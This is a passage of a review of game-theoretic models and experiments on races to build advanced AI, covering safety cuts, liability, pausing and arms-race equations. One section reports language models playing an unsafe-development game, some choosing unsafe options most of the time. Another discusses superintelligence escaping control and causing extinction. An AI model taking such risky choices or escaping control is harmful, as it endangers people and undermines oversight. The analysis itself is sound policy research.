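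The risk doubles because a team that knows it is weak would seldom win without cutting precautions, so it has little to lose by cutting them. When weak teams cut more than strong ones, the range of scores halves. Any given cut then raises a team's chance of winning by twice as much, so strong teams cut their precautions too. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a precaution level of 0.75, the same level every uninformed team would choose.

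If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4. The laggard could then catch up only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain if it won, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the laggard could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. A lead of 0.05 therefore means a 95 percent risk of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 52 percent.

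The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but public information is slightly safer than private information when enmity is 0.5. A less hostile laggard is less willing to risk disaster to win, so the leader can take more precautions with the same lead.

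Adding teams raises the risk in every case in the table, but can lower it when capability matters more. For example, with private information, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The highest score wins however small the margin, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can wait or agree to slow down. The safest case also requires teams to know nothing about their own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Teams are likely to learn more about their ability as they make progress.

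### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022; revised 2024) relaxes the first two assumptions for a race between two competitors. In its model, a higher score improves a competitor's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. How much it helps depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*.

In one common formula of this kind, a competitor whose score is *D* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mD*)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance of winning if *m* is 4 and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

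Suppose two teams with enmity of 1 know they are equally capable. Under this formula, each chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 50 percent when *m* is 4 and 90 percent when *m* is 20. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is 100 percent.

However, a less decisive race is more dangerous when one team is far ahead. If *m* is 4 and both teams know that one leads by 1, the leader takes every precaution, but the trailing team cuts its safety to 0.32 and wins about 22 percent of the time. The risk of disaster is about 15 percent, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it would be zero.

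Emery and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In moderately decisive races, competitors who learn that they are far apart take more precautions, because cutting them would barely change the result. Competitors who can't see each other's capability don't know whether the race is close, so they keep taking risks. Whether openness about progress makes a race safer may therefore depend on how much a small lead is worth, which is hard to measure in advance.

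The loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the risk rises as overall safety depends more on the loser's precautions. One reason is that losers tend to be weaker competitors, who take fewer precautions. Another is that each side can rely on the other's precautions and spend less on its own.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Precautions in these models take time but no money or staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe and delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed and the technology becomes more dangerous.

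A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an industry's firms split 100 units of resources equally. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed. The winner's chance of causing a disaster is the share of its own budget it spent on speed. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 100 if there is one. With *n* firms, each spends (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its budget on speed.

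| Firms | Share spent on speed (and risk of disaster) | Expected value for each firm | Expected value for a firm that stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −29 |

With five firms, each would be better off if nobody built the technology, but a firm that stopped alone would do even worse, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face almost the same risk of disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size in their own model, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the example, the critical size is three firms, but that number depends on the chosen payoffs and is not an estimate for the real AI industry.

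UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, suggests this may explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. They may want a rule that slows their rivals as well as their own firms. They could also have other reasons, such as expecting a rule that their own firm could meet more cheaply than its competitors.

A firm may also benefit from committing to limit its own spending on speed. If one of the two firms in the example commits to spending only 15 percent of its budget on speed, the other's best response is to spend about 18 percent instead of 20, because speed now adds less to its chance of winning. The first firm then expects 22 and the second 28, compared with 20 each without the commitment. Since the firm that commits gains less than its rival, each would prefer that the other commit.

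In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety changes when the number of competitors passes a critical threshold. UChicago Harris reports that, with few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms devote some of them to safety. Cutting every developer's access to computing power could therefore make development less safe in some markets.

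### When a laggard deploys a risky technology

A team that is behind may be able to wait until it understands the technology better instead of cutting corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds this option to a race between two states. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Each state's knowledge grows at random intervals, so the laggard may catch up. A disaster harms both states, and both consider it worse than losing.

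Whether the laggard gambles depends partly on how bad losing would be. In a simplified version of its choice, the laggard has one chance to deploy before the leader wins. Its technology has a 29 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, which the laggard values at −100. Otherwise the technology fails and the leader wins. If the laggard values losing at −60, waiting is worth −60 and deploying is worth −0.11 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = −47, so it deploys. If it values losing at only −20, waiting is worth −20 and deploying is worth −23, so it waits.

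A laggard with almost no chance of winning usually waits too. If its chance were 1 percent instead of 29, it would deploy only if the penalty for losing exceeded about 92. The weightlifters far down the ranking held back similarly.

A laggard that catches up understands the technology better, so it can use an equally effective version more safely. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that, in a wide range of settings, a close race is safer than one with a hostile and fairly capable laggard. A weaker or less hostile laggard waits while it is behind and starts deploying when it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because its teams can't wait.

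The leader may also deploy earlier to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappears if an accident harms only the state that deployed the technology, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold even then. A state can do itself great harm by hurrying. They note that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military rapidly adopted new aircraft.

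Making a technology somewhat safer can also increase the total risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' calculations, both states use their most powerful versions throughout the race if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. When the chance is between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 percent, both can hold back while one is behind, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Safety research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using their most powerful versions. A much larger improvement would reduce the total risk.

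### An experiment with human players

These models show what could happen if competitors behave as assumed, but there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. The most relevant evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, mentioned earlier, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran online. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished.

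Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 per round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Players could see each other's past choices and progress.

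Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth 2 pounds, and tied players took 50 each. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk if the maximum was 60 percent.

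Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither:

- **A higher maximum risk would make people play more safely.** Participants chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent.
- **People's attitudes to risk would predict their choices.** Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very uncertain one. These choices did not predict unsafe play.

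The payoffs may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. That choice carries a 6.7 percent risk of a setback when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and a 10 percent risk when the maximum is 90 percent. Expected earnings are about 103 and 99 respectively, compared with 59 for always playing safe. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent therefore made little difference to the temptation to move slightly ahead.

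Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent maximum after seeing that participants did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in that group, at 64 percent. The difference from the other two groups was statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that accounted for players' characteristics and earlier choices.

The other findings come from exploratory analyses, so they are more likely to be chance results. The clearest was that players tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round. But some pairs may have been more inclined to take risks throughout. In another regression that allowed for this, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

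The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen the safe option, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe one, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Players who chose the unsafe option in the first round tended to choose it more often later.

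The experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe play, because it had no comparison group in which people developed the technology without a rival. The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, so the results are weak evidence of how people treat risks to others.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants over the first five rounds (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026).

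| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Although their averages were similar, humans varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of strategies. Claude Opus 5, for example, almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, whereas humans behaved almost the same at 60 percent as at 90. The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of what humans did next. Among the models whose choices varied enough to compare, this was clearly true only of Claude Sonnet 5.

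When Pham and colleagues instructed a model to act as the most risk-seeking character instead of the most cautious one, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer's instructions could therefore greatly affect how an AI agent behaves in such a race.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on a small model that was not among the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. A model can therefore make plausible choices without working out their consequences. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

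In further races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither shows the steady increase in risk with more competitors that several of the models above predict. This is only weak evidence against those predictions, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round.

### When competition makes products safer

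Precautions reduce a competitor's chance of winning in all of these models. In many ordinary markets they can improve it, because buyers avoid products that fail, so competition can make products safer. Suppose a precaution costs a firm 5 and prevents a failure that would otherwise happen half the time. A failure would drive away customers worth 20 if they could switch to a rival. A firm with a rival would lose 10 on average by skipping the precaution, so it pays the 5. A firm without a rival would keep its customers either way, so it saves the money.

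Armstrong and colleagues' model can include such buyers with a small change to the score. If buyers can see each team's precautions and reward them, each unit of safety still lowers the score by 1 through lost speed but adds *b* through extra demand, so the score becomes *c* − (1 − *b*)*s*. When no team knows any capabilities, *s* becomes μ/((1 − *b*)*en*). In the first example, with two teams and a 25 percent risk, a *b* of 0.1 lowers the risk to about 17 percent, and a *b* of 0.25 removes it. If *b* is more than 1, a team improves its chance of winning by being safer.

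Insurers can reward precautions before anything goes wrong. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and sent engineers to inspect them. A factory owner could lose his cover for a dangerous boiler even if it had never exploded. This works best when insurers can estimate the risk from past accidents, and a technology that nobody has used before has none.

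Punishment after a failure may come too late to prevent the next one. Boeing developed the 737 MAX quickly to compete with a new Airbus model. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded it, and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion. Airlines already had another supplier and Boeing had a reputation to lose, but neither prevented the crashes. The losses gave Boeing and its competitors a strong reason to be more careful afterwards.

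Courts can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the firm and its insurers can pay. A company worth 50 with a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000 in damage expects to lose only 0.5, a twentieth of the expected damage. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race to AGI as one in which a failure can cost much more than the money invested. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a developer from taking such a risk, and the courts themselves might not survive a large enough disaster.

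## When one competitor's failure would harm them all

In the earlier example, the risk of a large enough private loss made both developers wait for more information, because a developer that waited could not suffer that loss. But waiting would not protect a developer from a worldwide accident, which would hurt it just as badly if its rival were the cause.

### Two developers who share the loss

Both developers now lose *D* if either builds the technology and it fails. The rest of the example stays the same, with an even chance of success, a prize of 60 and a coin toss if both try to build. If both wait, neither will build a bad technology, so each still expects 15.

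| | B waits | B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 15, 15 | −*D*/2, 30 − *D*/2 |
| **A builds now** | 30 − *D*/2, −*D*/2 | 15 − *D*/2, 15 − *D*/2 |

If B waits, A does better by waiting once *D* exceeds 30. If B builds, A gains 15 by building too, whatever the value of *D*, because B's building exposes A to the same risk of −*D*/2 either way. A larger *D* can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but it can't end a race in which each side expects the other to build.

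A larger *D* reduces the trust that restraint requires. A should wait if it thinks B will wait with a probability above 30/*D*. That threshold is 75 percent when *D* is 40, 30 percent when *D* is 100 and 3 percent when *D* is 1,000. With a private loss of 40, the threshold was only 50 percent, so a shared loss deters less than a private loss of the same size.

### Tan's suicide region

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in a model of two states that can each deploy AGI at any moment. The technology is worth *V* if it works, which it does with probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. The state that doesn't deploy gets a share *S* of the value. If the technology fails, both states lose *D*. The two expected payoffs are:

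- First to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- The other state: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state would rather deploy than let its rival do so when *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), the "preemption threshold", which does not depend on *D*. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), the "survival threshold". Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because states in it deploy even though the expected value of doing so is negative.

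Suppose that deployment costs 10, the technology works 80 percent of the time, the winner takes everything and *D* is 100. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If the technology is worth 25, the first state to deploy expects to lose 10 and the other expects to lose 20, so each hurries to be first. Doubling *D* raises the survival threshold to 62.5 but leaves the preemption threshold at 12.5. The suicide region therefore gets wider as the possible disaster gets worse. (Tan's proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

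However, the preemption threshold compares deploying only with letting the rival deploy. It leaves out the case where neither state deploys, which Tan values at 0 when he calculates the survival threshold. If the technology is worth 25 and the rival is certain to hold back, a state gets 0 from holding back and −10 from deploying. States in the suicide region are therefore playing a stag hunt, and racing is only one of its equilibria. Tan focuses on the racing equilibrium because he assumes the race has already begun and the rival will keep accelerating.

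He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue. Its payoff from waiting is 0, so the threshold for a first strike does depend on *D*. With the same numbers, the threshold would be 37.5, or 62.5 if *D* doubled.

A larger *D* can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes that its own system would work 80 percent of the time and its rival's 70 percent. It thinks going first would reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 when *D* is 100. This "saviour premium" covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy a worthless technology than let its rival go first. Both states can reason this way, though at least one of them must be wrong.

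Tan also expects "warning shots", meaning serious but limited accidents, to have little effect on the race, because they leave the prize intact. This holds in his model if the accident only persuades states that *D* is larger. But an accident that lowered their estimate of π from 80 to 50 percent would raise the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 20.

### Liability and prize-sharing

One of Tan's remedies would impose an extra loss on only the state or firm that deploys first. That state or firm would post collateral beforehand and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. A penalty that applied only after a disaster would be useless if nobody survived to enforce it.

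Tan calculates that the collateral should be 2*D*, because each of the two competitors would lose *D* in a disaster. In the example, collateral of 200 raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point where deployment starts to benefit the two sides combined. He admits that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin, but a smaller amount would still raise the threshold.

The collateral may not have to be so large. In Tan's formula, the deployer loses it only when the technology fails, but under his proposal, skipping certification is enough to lose it. If that loss were certain, collateral of 40 would be enough in the example, instead of 200. It would still be unclear who could make a powerful state pay.

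His other remedy is to share the prize, perhaps through a treaty that redistributes the profits. If the losing side received 40 percent, the preemption threshold in the example would again be 62.5. At 50 percent, neither side would gain by going first. Likewise, for the two developers above, giving half the prize to the one who doesn't build removes the advantage of 15 that building has against a rival who builds. Prize-sharing works without making anyone more afraid of the disaster, but the loser must believe that the winner will pay.

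### When a higher risk stops the race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk can stop firms from racing. Here too, a disaster ends both firms' profits. The danger begins when the leader's capability passes the safety threshold, which is the level that safety research has reached. The laggard's capability does not add to the danger.

One of their worked examples is easier to follow if its rates are scaled so that the firms discount future profits by 6 percent a year. A firm developing at full speed then adds 4 percentage points to its own yearly profit growth and takes 2 points from its rival's. Safety research advances at half of full speed, so pacing means developing at half speed. With a constant hazard beyond the threshold, the results are:

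| Hazard per year | Which plans are equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Racing only | Racing together adds 1 point of growth for each firm, which outweighs the hazard |
| 1% to 2% | Racing and pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone gives up 2 points of growth |
| Above 2% | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing down, even if its rival never does |

The last row differs from the two-developer example because a leader can lower the risk on its own. If the leader keeps to the safety threshold, nobody is in danger until the laggard passes that threshold. Until then, the leader gives up 2 points of growth and avoids a hazard of more than 2 percent.

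Both cutoffs depend on how much growth the firms would give up by pacing. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of full speed, they would give up less, and the cutoffs would fall to 0.5 and 1 percent. The cutoffs could be very high in a fast-growing industry. If a firm that slowed down alone would lose 30 percentage points of growth a year, racing would remain an equilibrium until the hazard reached 0.3 a year, a 26 percent chance of disaster within twelve months. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

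Cooperation between the firms can also be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that when solo development raises a firm's profits fast enough, the firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. A regulator therefore could not assume that cooperating firms were being careful.

### When the leader stops

Under the pacing plan, when one firm is ahead, the laggard develops at full speed until it draws level. The leader chooses how far beyond the safety threshold to go. It may pause immediately, race a little further first, or never pause. If it pauses, it waits until safety research or the laggard catches up.

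During a pause, a system already beyond the threshold remains dangerous until safety research catches up, and meanwhile the firms give up growth. With the growth rates above and a hazard of 1.8 percent a year, two evenly matched firms would pause rather than race only if safety research could catch up within about six years. The same firms, facing the same yearly hazard, might therefore agree to an early pause but reject a late one.

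A leader can also lose by pausing when its rival will never slow down. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces itself until such a rival draws level, and then starts racing, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep a leader racing if it has no hope that the rival will slow down in response.

### When firms can't see each other's progress

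The higher the hazard, the slower detection can be before pacing stops being an equilibrium. With the same growth rates, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 4 years at a hazard of 1.2 percent and about 30 years at 1.8 percent. Above 2 percent, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay. If the growth, discount and hazard rates were all ten times as high, the 4-year and 30-year limits would fall to about five months and three years.

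With such a delay, however, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, even above 2 percent. If two firms start level and one races in secret, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. Likewise, in the two-developer example, A could not prevent B's technology from failing by refusing to build its own.

### Whether a pause lowers the risk

These models differ mainly in what happens to the risk when one side stops. Tan assumes that a later deployment is safer because safety research has had more time, but he compares each state's payoff from deploying with its payoff if the rival deploys at that same moment. A state that holds back therefore gains no time for safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that holds back can gain some time.

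Suppose we change the two-developer example so that the technology fails half the time if only one developer tries to build it, but 60 percent of the time if both try, because each cuts corners. If B is building, A expects −0.5*D* from waiting and 12 − 0.6*D* from building. Waiting is better if *D* is more than 120, so the prospect of a large enough disaster does stop the race. If A's entry raised the chance of failure by only 1 percentage point, *D* would have to be more than 1,470 for waiting to be better.

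A pause can also lower the risk by persuading the rival to stop. Suppose *D* is 40 and A publicly commits to waiting before B decides. B then gets 15 from waiting and 10 from building, so it waits too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) develops this idea in a model where each firm keeps advancing until it stops for good. The danger there comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped.

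The only firm still developing should continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits is greater than the hazard. If another year would add 5 percent to its profits and carry a 2 percent risk of ending them, it should continue. When the gain falls to 2 percent, it should stop. If both firms are still developing at that point and A stops, B will see this and, as the only firm left, will want to stop too. A can predict this, so it stops. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium.

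This result fails when firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would give up its profits from further development long before its rival responded. Faster detection rules out this equilibrium, but each firm still wants the other to stop first, so both may stop slightly too late.

Firms must also trust each other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which both firms would do best to stop at once, and each fears that its rival may be a type that never stops.

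- With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. It gives each firm an incentive to keep developing until it confirms that the other has stopped, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

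Some heads of AI companies have expressed similar preferences. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer a joint pause, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both men were sincere, their companies are in a stag hunt. But a company that planned to keep racing could say the same without giving anything up.

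### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman, who argue that it is, start from two beliefs held by people who want to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. They argue that the same beliefs imply the dangers of war, loss of control and the collapse of the winner's own political order. A rival might attack an unfinished project to save its own nuclear deterrent, and the few people in charge of a finished system could overthrow their own government.

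These dangers affect the race differently. Loss of control harms both sides, so it does little to deter a state that expects its rival to race anyway. The threat of attack mainly deters a state from racing alone because, as Katzke and Futerman observe, a rival that thinks it can win has less reason to attack. The danger to the winner's own government reduces the value of the prize. If it cut the prize in the two-developer example from 60 to 20, the advantage of building against a rival who builds would fall from 15 to 5. This could discourage racing even without trust, unless the decision-makers expected to take power themselves.

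*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when the trust dilemma arises. In its model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*.

Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 40. Accelerating against a country that keeps to normal speed raises the chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 18 and a stag hunt if it is more. But if the other country is already accelerating, a country incurs *c* whatever it does, so accelerating too is better by 18 however large *c* is. The two-developer example follows the same pattern.

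Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore true when both governments think the added danger outweighs the added chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues also point out that their result assumes one country's acceleration is enough to create the whole risk. If a second country's acceleration added more than 18 to the shared loss, that country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

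Restraint also becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In another version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose a speed and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning some income from their technology in the meantime. If *c* is 10, a country facing a restrained rival gains 8 more when AGI arrives by accelerating than by also showing restraint. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, normal development has to earn only about 0.9 more per round than acceleration for restraint to be stable. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 8 more per round.

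*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as competitors that can sabotage each other. In the single-round game, cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman argue that even inspections that are far from perfect could allow cooperation, because mutual racing is so much worse than mutual restraint. The two-developer example seems to support this, since a 3 percent chance that the rival will wait is enough when *D* is 1,000.

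But they also assume that a state considers defeat by a rival's superintelligence as bad as human extinction. Suppose that any superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control and causing extinction, and that two racing states are equally likely to finish first. A state that holds back while its rival races is certain to suffer either defeat or extinction. If both race, its chance of suffering one or the other is 55 percent. If it races alone, the chance is 10 percent, and if neither races, it is zero.

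A state whose sole aim is to avoid both outcomes should then hold back only if it is more than 82 percent sure its rival will too, no matter how bad the outcomes are. Inspections that left a one in five chance of secret racing would not be enough. If the chance of losing control were 50 percent, the state would need to be only 33 percent sure. How reliable inspections must be therefore depends greatly on how dangerous the technology is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

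### Experiments with a shared loss

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether the threat of a shared loss makes people cooperate. They put students in groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay a total of 120 euros into a common account, an average of 20 euros per person. If it paid less, its members risked losing all the money they had left. The risk varied between groups, with ten groups at each level.

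| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected money left if everybody pays 20 | Expected money left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

A higher risk of loss encouraged cooperation. Yet half of the groups missed the target at the highest risk, even though reaching it would have left each member with five times as much money on average as paying nothing. A student who expects the others to pay too little has no reason to pay, however likely the loss is.

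In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported a similar experiment with groups of ten. Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much was enough.

An example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty have different effects. Suppose each of ten people will lose 50 unless the group contributes enough, and each unit costs its contributor 1. If the target is 150 and the group has contributed 149, whoever adds the last unit avoids losing 50. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. This is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the contributor, so nobody has a reason to contribute more.

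The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know where the safety threshold is and can stop exactly there. Developers of a new technology may have to guess where it is. If so, Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that fear of a shared disaster will restrain them less. However, both experiments used small sums of money, and neither offered a prize for getting ahead of the others. Such a prize would probably have made cooperation even harder.

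## Arms races between states and the treaties that limited them

In an arms race, hostile states build up their forces in response to each other. States have often kept arming even when both sides feared the war that might follow. Most arms races have no finish line, so strictly speaking they are contests rather than races, but the effort to build the first atomic bomb was an exception.

### Richardson's equations

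The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began working on a mathematical theory of arms races while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the influence of his two equations with that of supply and demand in economics:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the arms of countries A and B, and d*x*/d*t* is the speed at which A's arms are growing. The first equation has three terms:

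- *ky* is A's reaction to B's arms. A larger *k* means a stronger reaction.
- *ax* is what Richardson called fatigue. A's existing arms cost money and effort, which slows further growth.
- *g* is grievance, meaning every reason to arm that doesn't depend on B's current forces, such as ambition or an old quarrel. It is negative if goodwill is stronger.

The letters *l*, *b* and *h* do the same for B.

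Suppose B adds one unit of arms. A will eventually add *k*/*a* units, because at that point its extra fatigue offsets its extra fear. B will then respond by adding *kl*/*ab* units. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, this is less than one unit, so each round of responses is smaller than the one before and the race stabilizes. If *ab* is less than *kl*, each round is larger.

The full solution gives the same condition. Any gap between the countries' arms and their balance point changes at rates *r* that solve *r*² + (*a* + *b*)*r* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. The two solutions have a negative sum, −(*a* + *b*), and their product is *ab* − *kl*, so both solutions are negative, and every gap shrinks, only if *ab* exceeds *kl*.

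Let *a* and *b* be 1, and *g* and *h* be 10. If *k* and *l* are 0.5, *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.25, so the race is stable. It settles at 20 units each, since 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. Without a rival, each country would have stopped at 10. If *k* and *l* are 1.2, *kl* is 1.44 and the race never settles. Starting from no arms at all, each country's forces grow as follows:

| Years | *k* = *l* = 0.5 | *k* = *l* = 1.2 |
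|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.4 | 86 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 319 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 2,680 |

An unstable race can also lead to disarmament. If goodwill makes *g* and *h* −10 in the second case, the tipping point is 50 units each. Two countries that start with 45 each disarm completely in about eleven and a half years, while two that start with 55 each reach 100 in the same time. Richardson thought that Europe had been near such a balance in 1907 and 1908 and that slightly less arming might have prevented the First World War, though few historians would make so strong a claim.

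### What the equations leave out

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Neither country in the model chooses a strategy or looks ahead. A government that could foresee the second column of the table might offer a treaty, but the equations don't include that possibility.

The countries also have no budgets. In the unstable example, a country whose economy produced 1,000 units a year would have more than 1,000 units of arms after about 15 years. Economists often add national income to the equations to account for this.

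In the model, each country also knows exactly how many arms the other has. Overestimating the other's arms would have the same effect as reacting to them more strongly. If *k* and *l* are both 0.8, the race settles at 50 units each. But if each country overestimates the other's arms by half, it reacts as if its coefficient were 1.2, and the race becomes unstable.

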